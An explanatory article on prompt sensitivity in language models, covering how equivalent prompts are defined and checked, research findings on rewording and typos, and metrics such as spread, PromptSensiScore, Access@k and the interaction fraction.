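# Reducing the sensitivity of language model outputs to small prompt changes

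## What prompt sensitivity is and why developers want to reduce it

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's text output changes between prompts (the text given to the model) that ask for the same thing. Developers now build many ordinary applications by giving a model instructions in plain English instead of programming each rule. A small edit to those instructions can change results that the developers didn't mean to change.

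Customer support is a typical use of language models. Anthropic's developer guide *Ticket routing* describes an application that sorts customer messages under three labels: support, feedback and complaints; order tracking; and refunds and exchanges. Suppose a customer writes that a package is two weeks late. The application files the message under order tracking, and a clerk looks up the parcel. If a developer later replaces "analyze" with "examine" in the instructions, or adds a line break above the list of labels, the application might file the same message under support, feedback and complaints instead.

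That case is invented, but researchers have measured similar effects. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes experiments in which Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter of the University of Southern California varied the prompts for 11 text-sorting tasks. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers. Asking for the answer in a particular output format changed at least 10% of them. These results date from early 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

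A robust version of the support application would return "order tracking" before and after the edit, because neither the synonym nor the line break changes what the labels mean. It would still respond to meaningful edits. If the developer added a fourth label for late deliveries, the application should move the message to that label. Consistency alone is not enough, since an application that labels every message a complaint is consistent but useless. Anthropic suggests periodically running a standard set of inputs through a ticket classifier and aiming for at least 95% consistency, with separate targets for accuracy. That consistency target covers similar tickets over time, so a developer who also wants consistent results when the instructions are reworded has to add a test for rewording.

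### From prompt to answer

The ticket sorter runs on a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains once on broad data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The model reads and writes text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Most of what the ticket sorter sends to the model is a prompt template, fixed wording and layout with a marked slot where the application inserts each customer's message. The template with the extra line break and the template without it are two prompt variants. They are equivalent prompts if they should receive the same answer under the application's stated requirements.

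Anthropic's template also contains nine few-shot examples, which are sample messages with their correct labels. The model picks up the pattern from them without retraining.

To answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the selection. Lecturers at the University of Washington define it through the standard formula, in which s(w) is the score of token w, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens v:

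P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(v)/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "Order" and "Support", and "Order" scores one point higher. The model picks "Order" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, which developers usually request by setting the temperature to 0.

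Greedy decoding only removes chance from the selection. If an added line break raises the score of "Support" above that of "Order", the model will switch from always choosing "Order" to always choosing "Support". Lowering the temperature therefore does not fix prompt sensitivity, and developers cannot lower it on many current models anyway. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off. According to OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

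After pretraining, a foundation model only continues text, so if the prompt contains a film review, the model may write more of the review. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with the responses the developer wants. In its simplest form, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), each dataset has a single template, so the model is trained on only one phrasing of each task. Sadrieh interprets earlier studies as showing that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely unchanged.

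### Repeating, rewording and attacking

People who complain that a model is inconsistent may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A model may give different outputs when a user submits the identical prompt twice, which means it lacks run-to-run determinism. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* tells developers that generated content is non-deterministic. Sampling at a temperature above zero is one cause, and the way providers run the computation introduces others. The provider may also have changed the model between the two requests. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a framework for managing AI risk in finance, treats such changes as a risk separate from the model's inherent randomness. Developers usually guard against them by pinning the application to a dated snapshot of the model, as OpenAI recommends, but FINOS points out that outputs can still vary after pinning.

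Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model to give different outputs to equivalent prompts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) tests for it as "semantic robustness", which *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* defines as how much the output changes after minor edits that preserve the input's meaning. The test makes about five altered copies of each prompt by converting the text to lower case, adding keyboard typos, writing numbers as words, changing capitals at random, and adding or deleting spaces. It then compares the results with those for the original prompt. AWS calls robustness to such edits "a desirable property", and lower scores on its test indicate greater robustness.

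Someone may also choose a wording deliberately to make the model fail. IBM's evaluation tools measure this separately, with one metric for benign variation such as punctuation, typos and paraphrase, and another for deliberately crafted, harmful changes. The underlying weakness can be the same, and FINOS warns that attackers can exploit small changes of phrasing to get around a model's safeguards. But an attacker searches for one wording that works, while the owner of a ticket sorter wants to know how it handles the wordings that colleagues and customers produce in ordinary use.

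A deterministic model can still be highly sensitive to wording. It could give a different answer to each of ten equivalent prompts and repeat each answer exactly on every run. Mistaking random variation for sensitivity to wording is easier than mistaking determinism for insensitivity. With sampling switched on, one run of each of two prompt variants cannot show whether the wording or chance made the difference.

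### The Amazon call of winter 2024

In January 2024 AWS made prompt sensitivity an explicit research target. It did so through the Amazon Research Awards, a programme that funds academic researchers, and Amazon Science's *Amazon Research Awards issues winter 2024 call for proposals* presented foundation model development as a new focus area for that cycle. Amazon Science's *Foundation Model Development call for proposals* asked for work that would advance "the state of the art in terms of training methods" in one of four areas:

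1. reducing incorrect or nonsensical answers;
2. in the call's own words, "to reduce the sensitivity to tweaks to the input prompt";
3. asking clarifying questions when a question is ambiguous;
4. making the training and hosting of foundation models more efficient.

Researchers could apply from January 17 to March 6, 2024. Each selected researcher could receive $250,000 in AWS credits to spend on cloud computers that run on Trainium, Amazon's chip for AI workloads. Applicants did not have to use Trainium, though reviewers would consider whether they intended to explore new hardware. The call also encouraged applicants to explain what their work would add to knowledge of pretraining and evaluation methods.

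In the second area, the emphasis on training meant that a proposal for a better way of writing prompts would not have met AWS's aim, which was to develop models that need less careful prompting. The call did not define "tweak", and it set no measure of sensitivity and no target.

The money probably didn't fund any work on this aim. Amazon Science's *10 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* lists three recipients under the call. Two share a project title about uncertainty quantification for aligning language models, the third project is about model architectures, and neither title mentions prompt sensitivity.

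### Who should fix it

The main argument for having model developers reduce sensitivity is that they could do the work once, in training, for all applications, whereas application owners have to keep repeating it. Sadrieh sorts the methods available to an application's owner into three groups: estimating the model's bias towards certain answers and correcting for it, searching for a wording that works well, and asking the question in several wordings and combining the answers. The owner has to estimate the correction again for each setting and repeat the search whenever the task changes, while combining five wordings takes five runs of the model for every customer message. Because these methods don't change the model itself, the sensitivity returns as soon as the owner stops using them.

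Developers have to revisit their prompts when they change models. Anthropic maintains nine model-specific guides alongside the general advice in its *Prompting best practices*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns developers against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, advice that The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* summarized as starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job. Similarly, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The newer models evidently need fewer instructions, but someone had to run tests to find out that most of the earlier prompt work was no longer useful.

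How much of a carefully tuned prompt survives a change of model? Experiments from 2026 disagree:

- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers gave each model instructions tuned for a different one and tested it on 400 questions from ANLI, a benchmark about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports a mean gain of 3.5 points when a model used advice distilled from its own reasoning and 1.3 points when it used another model's. On two of the four kinds of task, the borrowed advice did slight harm on average.
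- The chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gave the most favourable result. Of 49 transfers between models, 31 helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. One prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.

So tuned prompts often remain somewhat useful, but a developer cannot rely on them without retesting. These experiments are more relevant to the effort of writing prompts than to sensitivity itself, because tuning usually adds guidance to a prompt rather than just rephrasing it.

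The opposing view is that users are responsible for writing precise prompts. Anthropic advises developers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know their norms, and to show the prompt to a colleague with little context, on the grounds that a prompt that confuses the colleague will also confuse Claude. On this view, many apparent defects in the model are really defects in the request. A prompt that leaves the task open has several reasonable readings, and it is acceptable for a change of wording to move the model from one to another. The third area of the Amazon call, on clarifying questions, fits this view well. A model that receives an ambiguous request should ask what the user wants rather than make the same guess for every version of the request.

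In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by comparing ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones on each of seven datasets. The fuller prompts stated the task and the permitted answers, while the minimal ones left out some or all of this. They took the minimal prompts from earlier studies and based the fuller ones on earlier work, and had the language model GPT-4o generate more where they could not find ten that differed enough. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% on average across the fuller ones. One reason they found is that after a minimal prompt, the model often gave all the permitted answers tiny probabilities, so comparing them came close to comparing noise.

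This is strong evidence that bad prompts cause much of the prompt sensitivity in some published results. But on a news-sorting dataset, every model did worse with the fuller prompts than with the minimal ones, and in several cases accuracy varied more across the fuller prompts. Pecher and colleagues concluded that clear instructions "are not enough to deal with all sensitivity by themselves". The best results came from adding few-shot examples and using instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning is done by the model developer. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the exact figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

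Users still need to give better models clear instructions, and may need to be even clearer with them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to information in its context, so conflicting guidance in an accompanying file can make it stop work early. This is sensitivity to content, and users who supply contradictory instructions cannot reasonably expect the model to ignore them.

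The view that users should fix the problem is harder to defend for the ticket sorter. Its template already follows the guides' advice by naming the labels, allowing exactly one per message and supplying nine examples. "Analyze" and "examine" are equally clear, so advice about clarity won't help the developer choose between them. The developer also doesn't write the customers' messages, which may contain typos, stray spaces and missing capitals.

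## Choosing prompt changes that should not alter the answer

A model's robustness to prompt changes is defined only once someone states which prompts should get the same answer, and that depends on the application. For example, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba doesn't change the tone, so a program that rates customer sentiment should return the same rating. But a program that detects duplicate questions should change its answer if "England" becomes "Turkey" in only one of the questions "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?", because the two no longer ask the same thing. Both examples come from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Beyond Accuracy*.

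### Stating the requirement

An equivalence set is a group of prompts that are all equivalent to one another, so they should all get the same answer. "Same" needs a rule. Let f(x) be the application's answer to prompt x, and let m(a, b) equal 1 if answers a and b match under the rule and 0 if they don't. The application is invariant on a set S if

m(f(x), f(x′)) = 1 for every x and x′ in S.

The application's owner chooses m. For the ticket sorter, two answers match if they carry the same label. If other software reads the output, the answers may also need the same machine-readable format and field names. An application that gives advice should state the same facts each time, though not necessarily in the same words. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, argue that the information should stay fixed but the style may vary with the context.

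A rule about facts is easy to get wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of how six models advise people who want to quit smoking, used a scoring program that searched for the names of prescription drugs. On a question about pregnancy, five of the models named the drugs to warn against them, while Grok 4.3 mostly left the names out and referred the user to a prenatal provider. The program recorded mention rates between 12% and 90%, although most mentions were warnings. A usable rule would have to compare what the answers advise about a drug rather than whether they name it.

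Benchmarks with an answer key allow a simpler definition. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built *Brittlebench*, a test suite that alters the questions in existing benchmarks. They treat a change as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question loses no information needed to reach it. The second condition matters because an altered question keeps its official answer even if it no longer contains enough information to work that answer out.

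Two prompts can also be equivalent for one part of a system and not for another. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) score routers, programs that choose which of several models should handle a query, by the fraction of altered queries they send to the same model as the original. Using this score assumes that the alterations never change which model would answer best. That assumption is doubtful for typing errors. If one model handles misspellings better, a router could sensibly send it the misspelled queries, even though the user should get the same answer with or without the errors.

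### Kinds of change

Researchers have usually sorted prompt changes by how much text they affect. PromptBench, a 2024 toolkit, imitated user errors at the character, word and sentence levels, according to Sadrieh. Huot and colleagues use five levels: typos, synonyms, altered syntax, full paraphrase and added rambling. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 changes in 11 families, partly so that "typos" will mean the same edit across studies.

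The amount of text changed doesn't determine whether the meaning changes. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats, which becomes a different request when "sleeping" replaces "hunting". A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the same meaning. When building a test set, it is more useful to separate changes that preserve meaning by construction from changes that somebody has to check.

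| Change | Example | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and separators | Two spaces for one; a dash for a colon after "Message" | By construction in ordinary prose, but not in code, where spacing can carry meaning |
| Typing errors | "package" → "pakcage" | Usually; check that the slip hasn't produced another word |
| Synonyms | "analyze" → "examine" | Needs checking, especially for technical terms |
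| Paraphrase | "Where is my parcel?" → "Can you find out what's happened to my parcel?" | Needs checking |
| Order of options or examples | Listing refunds before order tracking | By construction, if no item refers to another's position |
| Irrelevant added text | "I'm writing this on the train." | Needs checking against the application's requirements |
| Dialect | "color" → "colour"; "sweater" → "jumper" | Spelling by construction; vocabulary and grammar need a speaker of the dialect |

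Mechanical edits occasionally remove something essential from a question. Romanou and colleagues had a language model inspect 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words, and it found five where this had happened. Splitting "greater than" could damage the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could blur the relation between two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) checked even mild changes, such as renaming the characters in a maths problem or replacing "$5" with "5 dollars", and discarded any pair in which the change introduced an ambiguity.

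Synonyms are riskier than formatting changes. Tran used a language model to judge whether altered texts meant the same as the originals. It accepted every formatting change but only 74% of word-level changes, which included typos as well as synonyms. The test used just six source texts, so those rates are rough. Technical terms cause particular trouble. For example, replacing "characters" with "phonemes" (units of sound) in a programming problem about strings changes the problem. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) deals with this by telling the rewriting model to leave specialist terms alone and to return a list of every word it replaced, which a person can check quickly.

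Reordering the words in a sentence sometimes changes its meaning. "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" call for the same comparison, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" are different questions, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is safe if the match rule compares the text of the chosen option. A rule that compares letters will report a change whenever the right answer moves from B to D. An option such as "both of the above" rules out shuffling.

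Whether added text is irrelevant depends on the application. The age of a customer's baby shouldn't affect how a ticket is sorted, but it can change what medical advice is safe. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) includes an unsafe reply that advises drinking salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old.

Dialect is the least developed of these categories. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *This Treatment Works, Right?* that patients write to chatbots in a variety of dialects, but the closest changes in Tran's catalogue are switching from American to British spelling and rewriting in a more formal or casual register. Dialects also differ in grammar and vocabulary. In African American English, "the app be crashing" means that it crashes habitually, so "the app is crashing right now" is not an equivalent prompt.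 An American reader may take a British customer's "jumper" for a sleeveless dress. Sotic and Kamps restricted their analysis to English because they lacked a native speaker's understanding of the other languages and feared that machine translation would add ambiguity, and the same caution makes sense for dialects.

### Changes that must alter the answer

A test set made up only of equivalent prompts rewards a model for ignoring edits, including edits that matter. Consider an application that reads drug leaflets and records whether a pregnant patient may take each drug. "Safe in pregnancy" and "unsafe in pregnancy" differ by two letters, fewer than many typos change, and confusing them could injure someone. The test set therefore needs pairs x and y that look alike but require different answers, for which the application should satisfy

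m(f(x), f(y)) = 0.

Each answer must also be correct, since a model could change its answer and still be wrong. CheckList separates the two requirements into invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, in which it should change in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the sentiment rating more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before". They had trained a version of BERT, a language model of that period, to spot duplicate questions, and it got 98% of such pairs wrong.

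Models still made this error in July 2025. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six leading models on 50 programming problems after swapping a pivotal word in each, such as "max" for "min". Each resulting program was run against the tests for the original problem. Only 54% failed those tests, as a program written for the new task should. This was partly because the name of the function the models had to write still described the old task. With a neutral name, the figure rose to about 66%. Both figures may overstate how often the models adapted, because a program that was simply broken would also fail the tests.

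Opposite questions need more care than opposite statements. "Is this drug safe for migraine?" and "Is this drug dangerous for migraine?" should get opposite yes-or-no answers supported by the same evidence. A rule that compares the first word of each answer would mark a consistent model as inconsistent. Yun and colleagues instead used a judge model to classify whether each answer implied that the outcome in the clinical trials was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. Averaged over eight models, answers to positively and negatively framed questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question.

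### Producing and checking variants

It makes sense to check templates first, since one bad template spoils every question inserted into it. Sadrieh started from PromptSource, a public collection of templates written by people, and checked each one by hand against three criteria:

- *Applicability.* The template has to fit the current version of the dataset.
- *Task consistency.* It must not turn the task into another one. One template that failed had turned a sentence-completion exercise into topic classification.
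- *Solvability.* A reader must be able to work out the expected answer without special knowledge of the dataset.

The solvability check removed a template that produced the prompt "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected answer was "other location", a category in the dataset that the prompt doesn't mention. A model that replied "a place" would have understood the question but received no credit. Keeping such templates lowers every model's worst score and makes models look more sensitive than they are.

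Rewording whole questions requires a check on each rewrite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a careful procedure in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a study of 285 prompts about small emergencies. In each prompt, a person or animal at little risk and an object at greater risk both need attention, and the model says which it would deal with first. To find out whether the results depended on wording, the researchers did the following:

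1. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once. Its instructions listed what had to stay, including the numbers, the physical condition of everything in the scene, and both actions in their original order. They also banned new hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules and third options.
2. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, compared each rewrite with its original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judged whether the meaning was the same, whether the task's constraints had survived, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed.
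3. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any of the four points. They didn't repair the rejects, and they didn't use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep.
4. They read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning.

This left 262 matched prompts. In one, the original opens with a spaniel in a waterproof coat and the rewrite opens with the rain, but both ask which to move under an awning first, the dog or a watercolor painting. Four models answered every rewrite four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges of change consistent with the data) in brackets.

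| Model | Share of answers: original → rewrite | Change in points | Share of prompts with at least one such answer: original → rewrite | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% → 11.74% | −2.96 [−6.30, +0.28] | 36.64% → 30.92% | −5.73 [−11.89, +0.84] |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% → 19.47% | +2.10 [−4.82, +9.06] | 40.08% → 40.08% | 0.00 [−8.55, +8.56] |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% → 15.65% | −1.05 [−5.64, +3.78] | 38.55% → 33.21% | −5.34 [−12.90, +2.53] |
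| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% → 73.00% | −5.63 [−22.27, +9.78] | 84.35% → 81.30% | −3.05 [−19.92, +12.89] |

All eight intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift. They add that this doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect, and the intervals for Jev are wide enough to allow a large one. The average can also stay the same when answers to individual prompts change in opposite directions. The filter may make the test easier if judge models reject the wordings that models tend to misread and keep the ones they handle well. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the models tested.

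Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, added two automatic filters. One discards any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original. That suits a study of paraphrase, but it would discard prompts that differ only in using "examine" for "analyze", the kind of change the Amazon call was about. The other filter uses a model trained to tell whether one text follows from another, and keeps a paraphrase only if it and the original follow from each other. Checking both directions matters because an accredited photographer is a photographer, but a photographer may not be accredited. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. One weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and also served as a judge of them.

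Instructions to a judge should tell it to check whether two prompts set the same task, not how similar they are. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives a short version of such instructions, in which both prompts must have the same intent and constraints, with no requirement added or removed. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), software that measures similarity of meaning gave pairs of reworded instructions an average score of 0.93 out of 1. Three people rated whether the two versions required the same task, and their average was 76 out of 100. The scales aren't comparable, but only the human ratings bear on whether the versions are equivalent.

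Judge models also make obvious mistakes. The one in Tran's study accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". It also tended to reject rearranged JSON schemas (formal descriptions of a permitted output format), even though they allowed exactly the same outputs as the originals. Sotic and Kamps call verifying equivalence an open challenge, so it is worth having a person read a sample of both the accepted and rejected rewrites.

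### Ambiguous prompts

Some prompts have more than one reasonable answer. For example, "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", from *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), could be a request to translate the phrase or to name the marigold that Mexicans use on the Day of the Dead. The study found that models rarely ask which the user meant, even though they can often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to classify it. Supplying background documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

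A chatbot can do harm by failing to ask for missing information. The 2025 study of medical questions describes a patient who asks about "period bleeding" and a chatbot that assumes she is young and menstruating, without asking whether she has been through menopause. Bleeding after menopause needs a different response. A chatbot that made this assumption for every wording of the question would still pass an invariance test.

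The owner of a test set can leave out ambiguous prompts or make a clarifying question the required answer for the whole equivalence set. If a clarifying question is required, a rewording that settles the ambiguity, such as "How do you say 'flower of the dead' in Spanish?", belongs in a different set because it should get a direct answer. The owner faces the same choice when prompts lack information. When Ismailov and Asanova deleted 90% of the words in their programming problems but left the function's name, models still produced the standard solution in about 85% of cases. That is impressive if the user wanted the standard solution, but a question would have been better for a user who wanted something slightly different.

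The ticket sorter must return exactly one label, so it can't reply with a clarifying question. The message "My order arrived broken, when will the new one ship?" fits both order tracking and refunds and exchanges. Until the owner decides which label is right, no test can determine whether the sorter should give the same answer to a rewording of that message. The owner could specify in the template that replacements count as exchanges, and clearer instructions of this kind often reduce sensitivity as well. The owner could also add a fourth label for messages that a clerk should read.

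## Calculating how sensitive a model is

A test of prompt sensitivity produces a grid of scores, with a row for each question and a column for each prompt variant. A measure of sensitivity reduces the grid to one number, and two reasonable measures can disagree completely about the same grid. Suppose the owner of the ticket sorter tries three variants of the template on four customer messages, and writes 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

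| Question | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No message gets the correct label from all three variants, even though each variant labels half the messages correctly. If the owner compared only the variants' accuracy, they might conclude that the choice of variant doesn't matter.

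In the formulas below, s(q, v) is the score on question q with variant v, n is the number of questions, r is the number of variants, and A(v) = (1/n) Σ_q s(q, v) is the average score of variant v.

### Comparing the variants' averages

The most common measures use only the bottom row of the grid.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (1/r) Σ_v A(v) | 50% | How well does the model do with a variant picked at random? |
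| Worst-variant score | min_v A(v) | 50% | How badly could an unlucky choice of template turn out? |
| Spread | max_v A(v) − min_v A(v) | 0 | How much is at stake in choosing a template? |
| Standard deviation | √[(1/r) Σ_v (A(v) − mean)²] | 0 | How far is a typical variant from the mean? |

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues recommend the mean score across prompt variants for companies that build models, and the best-variant score for a developer who will put every input into one fixed template. That developer can search for a good template but should test the best one on new examples. The two scores can differ widely: on a task about rhyming words, the older models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B reached 74% with their best variants but averaged 17% and 15%. For platforms that serve many purposes, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the best score by 1 − (best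 − mean), which gives Falcon 0.32.

The spread comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). With ten randomly chosen formats for each task, they found a median spread of 7.5 percentage points. They call such figures lower bounds, because adding a format can widen the spread but never narrow it. A spread measured on ten variants is therefore not comparable with one measured on 100.

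Running hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that spends half its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of questions and concentrates on those that still have a good chance of being the best or worst. This let them cover 320 formats per task on GPT-3.5 for under $10 on average.

The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow as variants are added, and a single outlier affects it less than it affects the spread. It also reflects how the scores are distributed between the extremes. If 12 variants have a spread of 10 points, their standard deviation is about 2 points when ten score in the middle and one scores at each extreme, but about 5 points when half score at each extreme.

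The worst-variant score uses the single template that scores lowest over the whole test, whereas *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the worst of eleven wordings for each query and then averages the results. In the example, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 0%. The second is the right one when users write their own prompts, since they won't necessarily all choose the same bad wording.

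Measures based on the bottom row all miss changes that cancel out. Changes cancel out in real tests too. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When another language model judged the answers, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across 12 templates. But when people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, they found that Gemma-2 had answered 14% of those questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

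### Measuring changes on each question

The simplest way to catch these changes is to take the gap between the best and worst score on each question, and then average the gaps:

average gap = (1/n) Σ_q [max_v s(q, v) − min_v s(q, v)]

The gap is 1 for Q1, Q2 and Q3 and 0 for Q4, so the average is 0.75. This measure is crude with right-or-wrong scores, because one failure among 15 variants produces the same gap as seven.

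Per-question variance takes the frequency of failures into account. With s̄(q) as the average score on question q,

per-question variance = (1/n) Σ_q (1/r) Σ_v (s(q, v) − s̄(q))²

Q1 has an average of 2/3, so its variance is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 0.222. Q2 and Q3 have the same variance and Q4 has none, so the average variance across the four questions is 0.167.

Q4 lowers the average because the sorter gets it wrong with every variant. A model that failed every question would have a per-question variance of zero. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance on solvable questions only, those the model answers correctly with at least one variant. Excluding Q4 gives 0.222. Suppose a better model also got Q4 right with variant A. Its ordinary per-question variance would be 0.222 instead of 0.167, as if the better model were less robust, while the restricted figure would stay at 0.222. The restriction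 makes models harder to compare, though, because each is measured on a different set of questions.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare the variants in pairs. Their PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average difference in score between two variants on the same question:

PSS = (1/n) Σ_q [Σ_{v<w} |s(q, v) − s(q, w)|] / [r(r − 1)/2]

Two of the three pairs disagree on each of Q1, Q2 and Q3, so those questions score 2/3 and the PSS is 0.5. If the owner picks a message and two variants at random, there is a 50% chance that the model gets the message right with one variant and wrong with the other. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, but note that some tasks need more robustness than that. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same formula and 12 of their templates.

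For right-or-wrong scores, the PSS equals the per-question variance multiplied by 2r/(r − 1), which is 3 in the example. It is easier to explain than the variance but adds no information, and it also counts consistent failure as robustness.

What matters to users is often whether they can rely on an answer or can afford to try again. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, start from a(q), the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. They call a question reliable if the model succeeds with every wording tested, brittle if it succeeds with some, and absent if it succeeds with none. The example has no reliable questions, 75% brittle ones and 25% absent ones. If a user tries k randomly chosen wordings, then

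Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − a(q))^k

Reliable@k = average over questions of a(q)^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. With only a few wordings available, Faghih and colleagues estimate both by counting groups of k different wordings. In the example, every pair of wordings includes at least one success on Q1, Q2 and Q3, so Access@2 is 0.75. On each of these questions, both wordings succeed in only one pair out of three, so Reliable@2 is 0.25. The PSS is the difference between Access@k and Reliable@k.

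These two figures often rank models differently. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with mean scores within 2 points of each other, and in 53% of them Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal means. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5, which requires all five wordings to succeed, and 6.8 points behind on Access@5, which requires only one success.

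### Finding out whether a better template would help

If the same variant causes most of the failures, the owner can simply stop using it. Comparing the spread with the average gap shows how far this is true. The spread can never be the larger of the two. Let a be the variant with the highest average and b the one with the lowest:

spread = (1/n) Σ_q [s(q, a) − s(q, b)]

≤ (1/n) Σ_q [max_v s(q, v) − min_v s(q, v)] = average gap

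The inequality holds because, on any question, the difference between two variants can't exceed the difference between the best and the worst. The two sides are equal only if, on every question, a is best or tied for best and b is worst or tied for worst.

Sadrieh uses this to define the interaction fraction, the share of per-question sensitivity that no fixed ranking of the variants can explain:

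interaction fraction = 1 − spread / average gap

In the example, the interaction fraction is 1 − 0/0.75 = 1, so replacing one variant with another gains nothing on average. If variant B had caused all three failures on Q1, Q2 and Q3, the average gap and the per-question variance would be unchanged. But the spread would equal the average gap of 0.75, so the interaction fraction would be 0, and dropping variant B would solve the problem.

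Sadrieh measured the interaction fraction on 11 datasets with four models and found an average of 54%. The figures below are percentages, averaged over all the training runs in the thesis.

| Dataset | Task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | Does one statement follow from another? | 73 | 79 | 88 | 50 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Same | 73 | 81 | 90 | 59 |
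| ANLI, round 3 | Same | 77 | 77 | 88 | 60 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 80 | 78 | 93 | 51 |
| StoryCloze | Choosing the ending of a story | 44 | 71 | 75 | 29 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 21 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | | 56.8 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 40.5 |

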